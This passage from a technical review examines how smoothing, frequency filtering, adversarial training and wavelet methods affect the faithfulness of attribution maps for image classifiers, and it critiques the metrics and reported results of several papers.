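The choice of baseline also changes the ranking of methods. Filtered SmoothGrad was the best white-box method with the constant baseline, at 0.37, but with the noise baseline it scored 0.21, behind filtered Saliency at 0.28 and filtered Guided Backpropagation at 0.32. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) argues that any baseline will favour some attribution methods over others. Thomas Fel co-authored both that paper and the one on FORGrad.

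Muzellec and colleagues also rank methods by faithfulness plus μFidelity minus stability. Stability strongly affects this score, and its size seems to depend on the units of the map. Saliency's stability is 0.67 on ResNet50 and 0.00007 on ConvNeXt. Filtered Saliency ranks first on ConvNeXt with 0.53, ahead of Sobol with 0.49, although Sobol's faithfulness score is twice as high and its μFidelity is also higher.

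All measures that remove pixels are open to doubt because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes, they test the network on images unlike any it has seen. The alternative is to check whether a map highlights the object that a person has marked, but then a correct map scores badly whenever the network relies on the background. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that outperformed leading methods on existing measures.

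### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad acts as a band-pass filter on function frequency, while FORGrad filters the spatial frequencies of each gradient. Because they filter different quantities, they can complement each other, and SmoothGrad gained more from FORGrad than any other method did.

The user has to choose SmoothGrad's noise level. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024) that the usual rules of thumb for choosing it leave some noise in the maps, and they propose a variant, AdaptGrad, that removes more of it. SmoothGrad also takes a lot of compute, since 50 copies need 50 backward passes.

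Blurring the finished map takes almost no computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares blurring with SmoothGrad in a test that puts several photographs in a grid and measures how much of the attribution falls in the correct cell. Blurring Integrated Gradients and Gradient × input maps gave better results than SmoothGrad, except for Gradient × input on ResNet18. The blur also moved some attribution into neighbouring cells, which lowered the scores in a stricter version of the test.

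Averaging assumes that the noise changes the strength of the attribution at each pixel but not its position. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* disputes this and describes two ways in which noise could move attributions in a convolutional network.

Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the largest value in each window, and noise can change which value is largest. Suppose a window contains the values 1.0 and 0.9, and the noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. In about 24% of the noisy copies, the value that started at 0.9 becomes the larger one and receives the whole gradient.

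The other is ReLU, because noise can switch on a unit whose input z is negative. With noise of standard deviation s at the unit's input, its average output is

z · Φ(z/s) + s · φ(z/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below the given value. For z = −1 and s = 1, the average output is 0.08 instead of 0, and the gradient gets through in 16% of the copies. The article calls these "phantom activations", because they add attributions that the original image would not produce.

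Its measurements come from a weather model for France with a grid spacing of about 2.5 km. The attribution maps show how rainfall around Paris depends on high-altitude wind. With noise below 40% of the wind's range, the model's error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of mass of the attributions moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points. When the model ran for five steps, using each forecast as input for the next, the highest point of the map moved by up to 115 km.

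This is evidence that a network's predictions can stay the same while its attributions move. It is weaker evidence about image classifiers, because the model combines convolution with attention and downsamples with strided convolutions. Max pooling therefore probably did not cause the shifts. A centre of mass would also move if noise only added a faint gradient everywhere.

WassersteinGrad replaces the pixel-by-pixel average with a Wasserstein barycentre. It takes the absolute value of each map, scales it to a total of 1, and finds the distribution with the smallest total transport cost to all the maps. The transport cost is the amount of attribution moved times the squared distance it moves. If one copy's map has a peak at position 10 and another's has the same peak at position 14, the pixel-by-pixel average has two peaks of half the height, while the barycentre has one peak at 12.

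The faithfulness score here measures how often removing the top-ranked points changes the forecast more than removing random ones. On the five-step forecasts, this method scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, a difference well within the standard error of about 0.017. Stability improved much more, by about 21-fold on one measure for one-step forecasts. The method took about twice as long as SmoothGrad.

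For vision transformers, Wróbel and colleagues propose DAVE, a method that removes part of the gradient before averaging. A transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input, so its derivative has two terms. In one dimension, the derivative of w(x) · x is w(x) + x · w′(x). If w(x) = 1 + 0.01 · sin(200x), the weight stays within 1% of 1, but near x = 1 the second term swings between about −2 and 2. DAVE keeps only the first term and averages it over both the rotations described earlier and added noise. The result is less sensitive to rapid fluctuations in the weights, but it is no longer the network's gradient.

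### Hidden layers and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids most of the fine patterns by stopping at the last convolutional layer, but *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) notes that this also limits its resolution. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's faithfulness score was 0.31, slightly above that of filtered Saliency.

Herdt and colleagues look for a compromise in the hidden layers. As described in the previous sections, they correct checkerboards by averaging the gradient over shifted copies or by replacing each strided convolution with a smoother equivalent. They compared the layers of four networks using the insertion and deletion metrics, and a hidden layer scored better than the input layer in six of the eight comparisons.

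| Network | Measure | Best hidden-layer map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Insertion | 0.679 | 0.648 |
| ResNet34 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | Insertion | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| ResNet50 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.147 |

The four best maps all used DeepLift. The comparison favours the hidden layers, because each of their scores is the best of many layers and several versions of the network, while Grad-CAM's score comes from a single attempt.

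The two best insertion scores came from networks with the smoother replacement layers, and the two best deletion scores came from the original networks. For DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, the best layer for insertion was always deeper than the best layer for deletion on both networks. With DeepLift on ResNet50, the feature maps measure 14 × 14 at the best layer for insertion and 56 × 56 at the best layer for deletion. Coarser maps thus scored better on insertion and finer maps on deletion, as in the experiments with FORGrad.

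A network that marks tumours in tissue images shows the practical benefit. The attribution map at the input contained edges and noise, and the map at the last convolutional layer covered the whole tumour. The map at an early hidden layer of the corrected network picked out individual cell nuclei. Reading such a map requires assuming that each position in the hidden layer still corresponds to the same place in the image.

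### Training a network to maximise the score

A method can optimise insertion and deletion scores directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce attribution maps for an existing classifier. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels with the highest scores, replaces the rest with black, a blurred version of the image or noise, and adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for the original class. Training for ResNet50 took about 12 minutes, and each map then needs only a forward pass.

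They compared it with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. These are the faithfulness scores without FORGrad:

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

RISE did much better than the gradient methods on ResNet50 and VGG16, but unfiltered Integrated Gradients beat it on the other two networks. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps suit some convolutional networks but may be a disadvantage for networks that divide the image into patches.

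FORGrad helped much less here than in the original experiments. It raised Saliency from 0.294 to 0.308, Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407, and Grad-SHAP, a related gradient method, from 0.343 to 0.354. Ra-NEM scored 0.607 in the same comparison.

Møller and colleagues label these numbers as results for ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores are averages over all four networks. If the filtered scores are for ResNet50, FORGrad lowered Saliency's score from 0.396 to 0.308 and barely changed that of Integrated Gradients. If they are also averages, the gains are real but small, and the right figure for Ra-NEM is its average, 0.494. Either way, Saliency did not rise by 0.10 as it had before. The set-ups also differ, since Møller and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image, while Muzellec and colleagues used a constant value.

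Ra-NEM is open to the charge of circularity even more than FORGrad, because it fits a whole network to the measure instead of one cut-off. Møller and colleagues respond with other tests, in which Ra-NEM's maps were the most stable on average and changed when the classifier's weights were randomised. On ResNet50, blacking out 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. This last test also removes pixels, so it is not independent of the training objective.

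Ra-NEM's maps are not especially smooth. For a photograph of a hammer, its map traced the shaft and the outline of the head, while the other masking methods marked the general area. A map can therefore score well on insertion and deletion without being as coarse as RISE's.

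## Whether the fine grain in attribution maps is noise

Muzellec et al. and Mehrpanah et al. agree that input gradients contain a lot of fine detail and that the network's architecture is a major cause. Muzellec et al. consider this detail uninformative and filter it out. Mehrpanah et al. think it reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, and that a smoothed map therefore explains a smoother function than the one that made the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether the detail is noise.

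"Noise" can mean that the grain is false, because the output does not respond to those pixels in the way the map indicates. It can also mean that the grain is accurate but useless, for example because any network with the same layers would produce it. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the other.

### Predicting the output from a filtered gradient

Muzellec and colleagues' main evidence is a test of how well a filtered gradient predicts the network's output. For a small change ε to an image x, the gradient gives a linear prediction, the first-order Taylor approximation:

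f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

Here ε is an array the size of the image, and the dot means multiplying it by the gradient pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Muzellec and colleagues removed all the gradient's frequencies above a cut-off, which they varied from 224 (no filtering) down to 5. They then divided each prediction error by the error obtained with the unfiltered gradient. As controls, they replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy of itself, uniform noise, or a smooth blob at a random position.

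Even heavy filtering left the error close to that of the full gradient, while the controls had much larger errors. On ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the errors for the zeros and the shuffled gradient reached about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are "non-informative and can be considered as noise", though in their appendix they more cautiously describe them as less informative than the low frequencies.

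The result depends on which frequencies ε contains. Parseval's theorem states that the sum of products of two arrays equals, up to a constant, the sum of products of their Fourier coefficients. If E and G are the transforms of ε and of the gradient for an N × N image, then

ε · ∇f = (1/N²) · Σₖ E*(k) · G(k)

where k runs over all pairs of horizontal and vertical frequencies and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. Each frequency in the gradient is multiplied only by the same frequency in ε. If ε has nothing above the cut-off, the terms that the filter removes are already zero, and the filtered gradient predicts exactly as well as the full one, however grainy the full one is.

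The model y = 0.1a + 10b from the section on input gradients shows how much this matters. Here a is the amount of a coarse wave and b is the amount of a fine one. A low-pass filter removes the 10 from the model's gradient and keeps the 0.1. The table gives the share of the output's variance that the filtered gradient does not predict if a and b change independently.

| Type of change | Typical change in a | Typical change in b | Variance missed |
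|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse only | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Mostly coarse, as in photographs | 10 | 0.1 | 50% |
| White noise | 1 | 1 | 99.99% |

Muzellec and colleagues report errors "over different values of ε" but give neither the distribution nor the size of ε. It seems unlikely to be white noise. If it were, the variance missed would equal the share of the gradient's power above the cut-off. For the zeros to do ten times worse than a gradient filtered at 5, that share could be at most about 1%. A circle of radius 5 contains only about 80 of the 50,176 coefficients of a 224-pixel image, so those 80 would have to hold nearly all the power. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own spectra, which show white-box maps with substantial power at almost every frequency.

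More likely, ε varied smoothly across the image, in which case the filtered gradient's good score follows largely from the choice of ε. But ε was probably not a uniform brightening. Shuffling the gradient's pixels within an image leaves their sum unchanged, so the shuffled gradient would have predicted the effect of a uniform change just as well as the original.

Repeating the test with ε confined to one frequency band at a time would settle whether the fine grain is noise. Yin and colleagues' tests suggest that networks respond to fine waves added to the input, but those waves were strong, and a gradient describes only the network's response to small changes.

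### Sensitivity that comes from the architecture

Muzellec and colleagues found nearly the same spectral slopes in an untrained ResNet50 as in a trained one, and they infer that the high frequencies come from the architecture and not from training. This is a reasonable reading of the slopes, but grain that comes from the architecture can still be accurate. The checkerboard that a strided layer adds to the gradient is part of the network's true derivative, both before and after training.

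*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of the input gradient, suitably scaled, is the gradient with respect to the waves in the image. A large coefficient at 100 cycles per image therefore means that adding a little of a wave at that frequency would change the output a lot. Krishnamachari also found that the dataset, training method and architecture all affect which frequencies a network is most sensitive to.

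Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, analysed stacks of convolutional layers with a stride of 1 and no activation functions, treating opposite edges of the image as joined. The architecture of such a network guarantees that the input change with the largest effect is a single Fourier wave, and the trained weights determine the wave's frequency. An attacker could exploit this sensitivity whether or not training created it.

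An accurate pattern may still not help explain a decision. If a network produced the same checkerboard for every image and every class, the checkerboard would not help explain why the network classified one photograph as a dog. The spectral slope cannot show whether this happens because it does not include phase, and therefore position, so two maps with specks in different places can have the same slope. A better test would isolate the high-frequency part of each map and compare it across images and classes, and before and after training.

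A derivative can also be correct only over a range too small to matter. Suppose a max-pooling window lies directly over two pixels with values 0.500 and 0.499. The second pixel gets a gradient of zero, although raising it by 0.002 would make it the maximum. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so this gradient is valid only for increases too small for the file to record. Averaging gradients over a slightly wider range of inputs, as SmoothGrad does, may then describe the network's behaviour better than the exact derivative.

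### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues quantify the cost of smoothing with the explanation gap. If f is the network and f̃ is the smoother function that a method in effect explains, the gap is the squared difference between their gradients, integrated over the training data:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For SmoothGrad, f̃ is the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the image. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this holds only if SmoothGrad averages signed gradients. If it averages their absolute values, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

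FORGrad filters the gradient at the original image, so its maps do not describe a network that blurs each image before classifying it either. That network's gradient would also be filtered, but it would be evaluated at the blurred image.

The explanation gap is closely related to the Taylor test. If ε is white noise with variance s² at each pixel, the mean squared difference between the predictions from the original and smoothed gradients is s²‖∇f − ∇f̃‖². For each image, the gap therefore measures how much worse the smoothed gradient is than the original at predicting the effect of small white noise. For FORGrad, the gap equals the gradient's power above the cut-off, apart from a constant.

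So the dispute is largely about which changes to an image an explanation should cover. Changes typical of photographs contain little fine detail, so for them a gradient filtered to remove its fine detail may be almost as good as the full one. If the explanation should cover all changes of equal size, including adversarial ones, the fine detail matters in proportion to its power in the gradient.

### Expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap

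Because f̃ is usually implicit, Mehrpanah and colleagues do not measure the gap directly. They use the change in expected frequency (EF), the power-weighted average frequency of a map:

ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) − EF(smoothed map)|

To justify this, they model the network with a Laplace kernel and derive that the gap and ΔEF scale the same way when the kernel is very wide or very narrow. The connection is loose because two quantities can scale the same way and still give different rankings of explanation methods.

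The table shows the expected frequency of each method's maps, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10⁴, with ΔEF in brackets. The small convolutional networks were trained on Imagenette, and ResNet50 and the vision transformer were trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, softplus (β = 0.9) | ResNet50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
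| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| DeepLift | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 1.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

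The value of 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet50 is almost certainly a misprint. It would make Grad-CAM by far the grainiest method, with a ΔEF of 0.870. A value of 0.133 would fit both the printed ΔEF of 0.130 and the coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps. Another table in the paper lists 1.197 for Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, where 0.197 would fit the other values.

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% on the small ReLU network but by only 6% on ResNet50, and it hardly changed the vision transformer's maps. The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad maps (0.202 against 0.286) and had no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations can be smooth without being less faithful. But their method smooths the classifier rather than the explanation. The softplus network is a different function from the ReLU network, and the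 smoothest networks reached lower accuracy when training ran to the end.

ΔEF is a seriously flawed measure of faithfulness because it ignores position. If we mirror a gradient map from left to right, its power at each distance from zero frequency stays the same, so ΔEF is zero. But specks that were on the dog may now be on the grass, and the true gap would be large. Mehrpanah and colleagues list insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage of the measure, but most of what an attribution map conveys is position. An untrained ResNet50's gradient might also score well as an explanation of the trained network, since the two networks' gradients have similar spectra.

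Expected frequency is an average, so it can also stay the same when the spectrum changes. A map with half its power at 10 cycles per image and half at 50 has the same expected frequency as a map with all its power at 30. The measure replaces pixel values with their ranks, which removes the size of the gradient, and the true gap includes that size.

A large ΔEF shows that a method has changed the map substantially, but a small one is weak evidence that the map is faithful. Integrated Gradients, for example, has a ΔEF of only 0.007 on the small ReLU network, although it averages gradients over many images and multiplies them by pixel differences. Signed SmoothGrad doesn't require a stand-in, because subtracting its map from the plain gradient gives the difference in the formula directly.

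Even an exact measurement of the gap would depend on the plain gradient being the right standard. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, which Mehrpanah co-wrote, describes the gradient as biased towards exaggerating high-frequency features. If so, some departure from the gradient may be an improvement. The grain would then reflect real sensitivity but overstate how much fine detail contributes to the network's answer.

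### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training offers a way to separate the effect of the weights from that of the architecture. It finds the small perturbation δ that raises the error L most for each training image, then adjusts the weights θ to lower that error:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The pooling layers and strides stay the same, but the plain gradients look much cleaner and tend to follow the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) credit this observation to Tsipras and colleagues (2019) and the name "perceptually-aligned gradients" to Kaur and colleagues, who found the same effect in networks made robust by averaging over random noise. Santurkar and colleagues used these gradients to generate rudimentary images by repeatedly changing an image to raise one class score.

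Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training shifts perturbations towards low frequencies. Since attacks follow the gradient, this also suggests that training affects how grainy a map is, so the architecture alone cannot determine it.

The grain could still be present but hidden by a stronger signal, because maps are usually rescaled for display. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They found that adversarial training reduced the sum of the gradient's absolute values for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. The reduction was significant even with a small perturbation limit that left accuracy about the same.

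### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues explain the cleaner gradients geometrically. Realistic images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel arrays. A small change along the surface gives another realistic image, while a change perpendicular to it, such as random speckle, does not. They call a network off-manifold robust if perpendicular changes account for little of its response to noise:

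E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

u is random noise, u_off is the part of it perpendicular to the manifold, and ρ is a small number. They prove that for very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the manifold. The calculation is the same as for white noise in the Taylor test, with perpendicular directions in place of frequencies above the cut-off. High frequencies and perpendicular directions are related in practice, because photographs contain little fine detail and random grain is mostly perpendicular to the manifold. Sharp edges are an exception, since they contain high frequencies but are realistic.

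Many methods for making networks robust in effect penalise the gradient's squared length, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its components along the manifold and perpendicular to it. Training should remove the perpendicular component first, because shrinking it doesn't make training images harder to tell apart, as shrinking the component along the manifold does. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof.

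Removing the fine grain can also remove useful information from the model's predictions. In the one-layer model from the section on training, adding the penalty ½μΣvₖ² to the error changes each final weight from cₖ/λₖ to cₖ/(λₖ + μ), where λₖ is the wave's variance and cₖ its covariance with the label. Without the penalty, the coarse wave's weight was 1 and the fine wave's was 8, although both were equally informative. With μ = 0.1, the weights are 0.91 and 1.08. The gradient is much smoother, but the model has lost most of the fine wave's contribution to its predictions.

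Srinivas and colleagues tested their account on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks trained to different levels of robustness. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split random noise into parts along the manifold and perpendicular to it. Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to the perpendicular noise. As robustness increased, this sensitivity fell, while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. With still more robustness training, the networks also became insensitive to noise along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply.

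They also compared each network's gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of how to make an image more typical. The two were most similar at intermediate robustness, before accuracy fell. They measured similarity using another network's features, which match human judgements of similarity well, so the score partly reflects how natural a gradient looks to people.

On this account, much of the grain in an ordinary network's map is accurate, but it describes sensitivity to changes that photographs rarely contain. An engineer can probably ignore that grain when studying how the network distinguishes dogs from cats in real photographs, but not when looking for weaknesses against attacks.

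Clean gradients may also leave out the background. Srinivas and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero wherever the image carries no information about the class. To test whether robust networks behave this way, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to handwritten digits. A standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. In real datasets the background often helps predict the class, so even an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight it in those cases.

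### The effect of the attack on the map

Lunk and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for why the maps are sparse, meaning that most of their values are close to zero. The usual form of adversarial training lets every pixel change by up to a fixed amount r. In a linear model, the worst perturbation changes the output by r times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of its absolute values. Training against this perturbation therefore penalises the ℓ1 norm, which favours gradients concentrated in a few pixels. For example, the gradients (3, 0) and (2.1, 2.1) have almost the same length, but their ℓ1 norms are 3 and 4.2.

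They prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the network's width grow, and the perturbation limit and weight penalty shrink at matching rates, the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible error. Among such classifiers, this one minimises a combination of the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and a measure of complexity. The theorem applies to a close variant of adversarial training and does not cover the original procedure or deeper networks.

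In their experiments, sparsity increased with the perturbation limit when the limit applied to the change at each pixel, but not when it applied to the perturbation's overall length. The maps therefore look sparse partly because of the attack used in training. Sparsity also differs from smoothness, since a map with a single bright pixel is as sparse as possible but has equal power at every frequency.

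*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured the drawbacks of adversarial training. Each cell in the table gives the value for ordinary training, then for adversarial training. The Gini index measures sparsity. Relative output stability compares the change in a plain gradient map with the change in the network's outputs, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Gini index | Relative output stability |
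|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

The maps became steadier when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, but they changed more relative to the outputs. This may be partly because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the outputs, and a robust network's outputs change less. Adding a Gaussian blur to an early layer's feature maps during adversarial training lowered the scores to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77, with little effect on sparsity.

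In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more trustworthy. The blurred networks are 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones, and their maps do not explain the ordinary networks' decisions.

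## Attributing decisions to frequencies instead of pixels

A pixel's brightness is the sum of all the waves that pass through it. If an attribution map marks a fox's ear, the network may have used the ear's outline, the fur inside it, or both, and the map looks the same in each case. Smoothing the map does not show which the network used, because it only changes how precisely the map shows position.

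Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, introduce a method that scores details of different sizes separately. In their example, a pixel attribution map of a fox image marks the ear and a hind leg. According to their method, the ear mattered at a scale of 1 to 2 pixels, which corresponds to fur, and at 2 to 4 pixels, which corresponds to the ear's shape. The hind leg mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels, for its overall shape. To make such distinctions, a method has to describe the image in a different basis, as a sum of patterns instead of a grid of separate pixels.

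### One output, added up in two ways

The row of pixels from the first section, 9, 5, 7, 3, is the sum of an average brightness of 6, a coarse wave of +1, +1, −1, −1 and a fine wave of +2, −2, +2, −2. Suppose a linear model has the gradient 1, −2, 2, −1. Multiplying each component by the gradient, pixel by pixel, gives this table:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
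| Average brightness | 6 | −12 | 12 | −6 | 0 |
| Coarse wave | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Fine wave | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 9 | −10 | 14 | −3 | 10 |

The bottom row is the ordinary Gradient × input map, and the last column is the same method applied to frequencies. The scores in each add up to the model's output of 10. Pixel 2 has a strongly negative score in the pixel map, mostly because of the average brightness, which has no effect on the output overall. The fine detail at that pixel raises the output by 4.

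Gradient × input always has the same total over frequencies as over pixels. This follows from Parseval's theorem, which the previous section applied to a small change ε and which also applies to the whole image. In the example, the four frequencies contribute 0, −1, 12 and −1. The coarse wave contributes −1 twice because it has a positive and a negative frequency. In a non-linear network the two totals are still equal, but they need not equal the output.

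### The gradient for one band

The gradient with respect to one frequency band is the input gradient filtered to that band. To see why, let P be the filter that keeps the band, and change the image by a small amount ε that lies entirely within it, so that Pε = ε. The output then changes by

∇f · ε = ∇f · Pε = P∇f · ε

The last step holds because frequencies outside the band contribute nothing to either product. The filtered gradient P∇f therefore predicts the effect of every small change within the band. Lin and colleagues, who used this identity to follow gradients through training, write it as

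∂L/∂X⁽ᵏ⁾ = F⁻¹(F(∂L/∂X) ⊙ M⁽ᵏ⁾)

where L is the error, F is the Fourier transform, M⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 inside band k and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They present it as an approximation that saves a separate backward pass for each band. For the gradient at the complete image, it is exact. Taking the gradient at an image that contains only one band would give a different answer, because different ReLUs would be active.

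By the same identity, the low-pass gradient in FORGrad equals the gradient with respect to the image's low frequencies. Splitting a gradient into bands doesn't remove the patterns that downsampling layers add to it, so a large gradient in a band containing those patterns may be partly due to the architecture.

### Removing one band at a time

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, avoid gradients because gradient maps can contradict each other after a tiny change to the image. Their method, Occluded Frequency, removes one frequency from the image and records how far the class score f falls:

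O(i) = f(x) − f(x without frequency i)

In the linear example, removing the fine wave lowers the output from 10 to −2, so the wave's score is 12, as in the table. In a real network the two methods can disagree, because removing a whole frequency is not a small change. The implementation uses the discrete cosine transform and removes all components of the same frequency together.

They compared an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained versions and plotted the average scores for each class. The lowest frequency mattered most in every network. The ordinary network also had high scores at middle and high frequencies, where the adversarially trained networks' scores were close to zero. In one correctly classified image, removing the highest-scoring frequencies made a barely visible difference.

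Wang, Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for attackers to prefer high frequencies, but their proof doesn't support it. They prove that the sum of the absolute pixel changes is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient, so a large change in that coefficient requires a large total pixel change. The same bound holds for every other frequency, since each coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of absolute value 1.

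Occluded Frequency returns one number per frequency and no positions, so it cannot separate the fox's fur from the grass. It also makes unnatural images, because removing a wave adds its negative everywhere. This can put faint stripes across a plain sky, and the network may react to the stripes instead of the missing information. Like the first searches for frequency shortcuts, the method can also miss frequencies that duplicate each other.

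### Wavelets

A wavelet is a short wave that fades out on both sides, so it has a position as well as a scale. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, compares neighbouring values. For the row 9, 5, 7, 3, the first step takes half the difference within each pair (2 and 2) and the average of each pair (7 and 5). The second step does the same to the two averages, which gives a coarse difference of 1 and an overall average of 6. Gradient × input is 6 for the fine detail on the left, 6 for the fine detail on the right, −2 for the coarse difference and 0 for the overall average. The total is again 10, and the fine wave's 12 is now split equally between the left and right pairs.

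For images, the transform separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at each step. The drawback is that each scale covers a wide range of frequencies, with the highest about twice the lowest.

WCAM, the method in the fox example, treats the network as a black box. It divides an image's wavelet transform into a 28 × 28 grid, weakens random combinations of the 784 cells, rebuilds the images and runs the network on them. A cell's score is its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that involves this cell, alone or together with others. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies WCAM to a network that looks for solar panels in aerial photographs. In one image, a panel mattered at three scales, while a swimming pool mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels, which is 0.4 to 0.8 m on the ground at 0.1 m per pixel.

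On 100 ImageNet images with ResNet50, WCAM had a μFidelity of 0.191, compared with 0.112 for Integrated Gradients and 0.108 for the pixel version of the Sobol method. When Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues summed WCAM's scores over all scales to get an ordinary pixel map, μFidelity fell to −0.037. They say WCAM does better because it identifies coarse scales as essential. A map that ranked coarse scales above fine ones for every image, without using the network, might have much of the same advantage.

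Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use gradients instead. Their method, WAM, backpropagates to the wavelet coefficients and either averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad, or integrates them along a path from a baseline, as in Integrated Gradients. They prove that the scores from the path version add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. They limit the proof to smooth wavelets, which seems unnecessary because rebuilding an image from its coefficients is linear for any wavelet, including Haar.

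The table shows averages over four networks, each tested on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Method | Faithfulness | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, noisy copies | 0.386 | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| WAM, path | 0.373 | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.107 | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.164 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.009 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.228 |

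WAM's lead in faithfulness is large, but the insertion test for WAM adds wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A few coarse coefficients produce a blurred version of the whole picture, while the same number of pixels produces scattered dots. Inserting coefficients from coarse to fine, without using the network to rank them, would be a useful control. WAM has no advantage on μFidelity. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also have far lower faithfulness scores here than in the FORGrad experiments.

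In another check, switching between three types of wavelet left the insertion and deletion scores for images unchanged to eight decimal places. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of wavelet doesn't matter. But different wavelets should produce at least slightly different partial images, so the identical scores may mean that the wavelet setting had no effect in the test.

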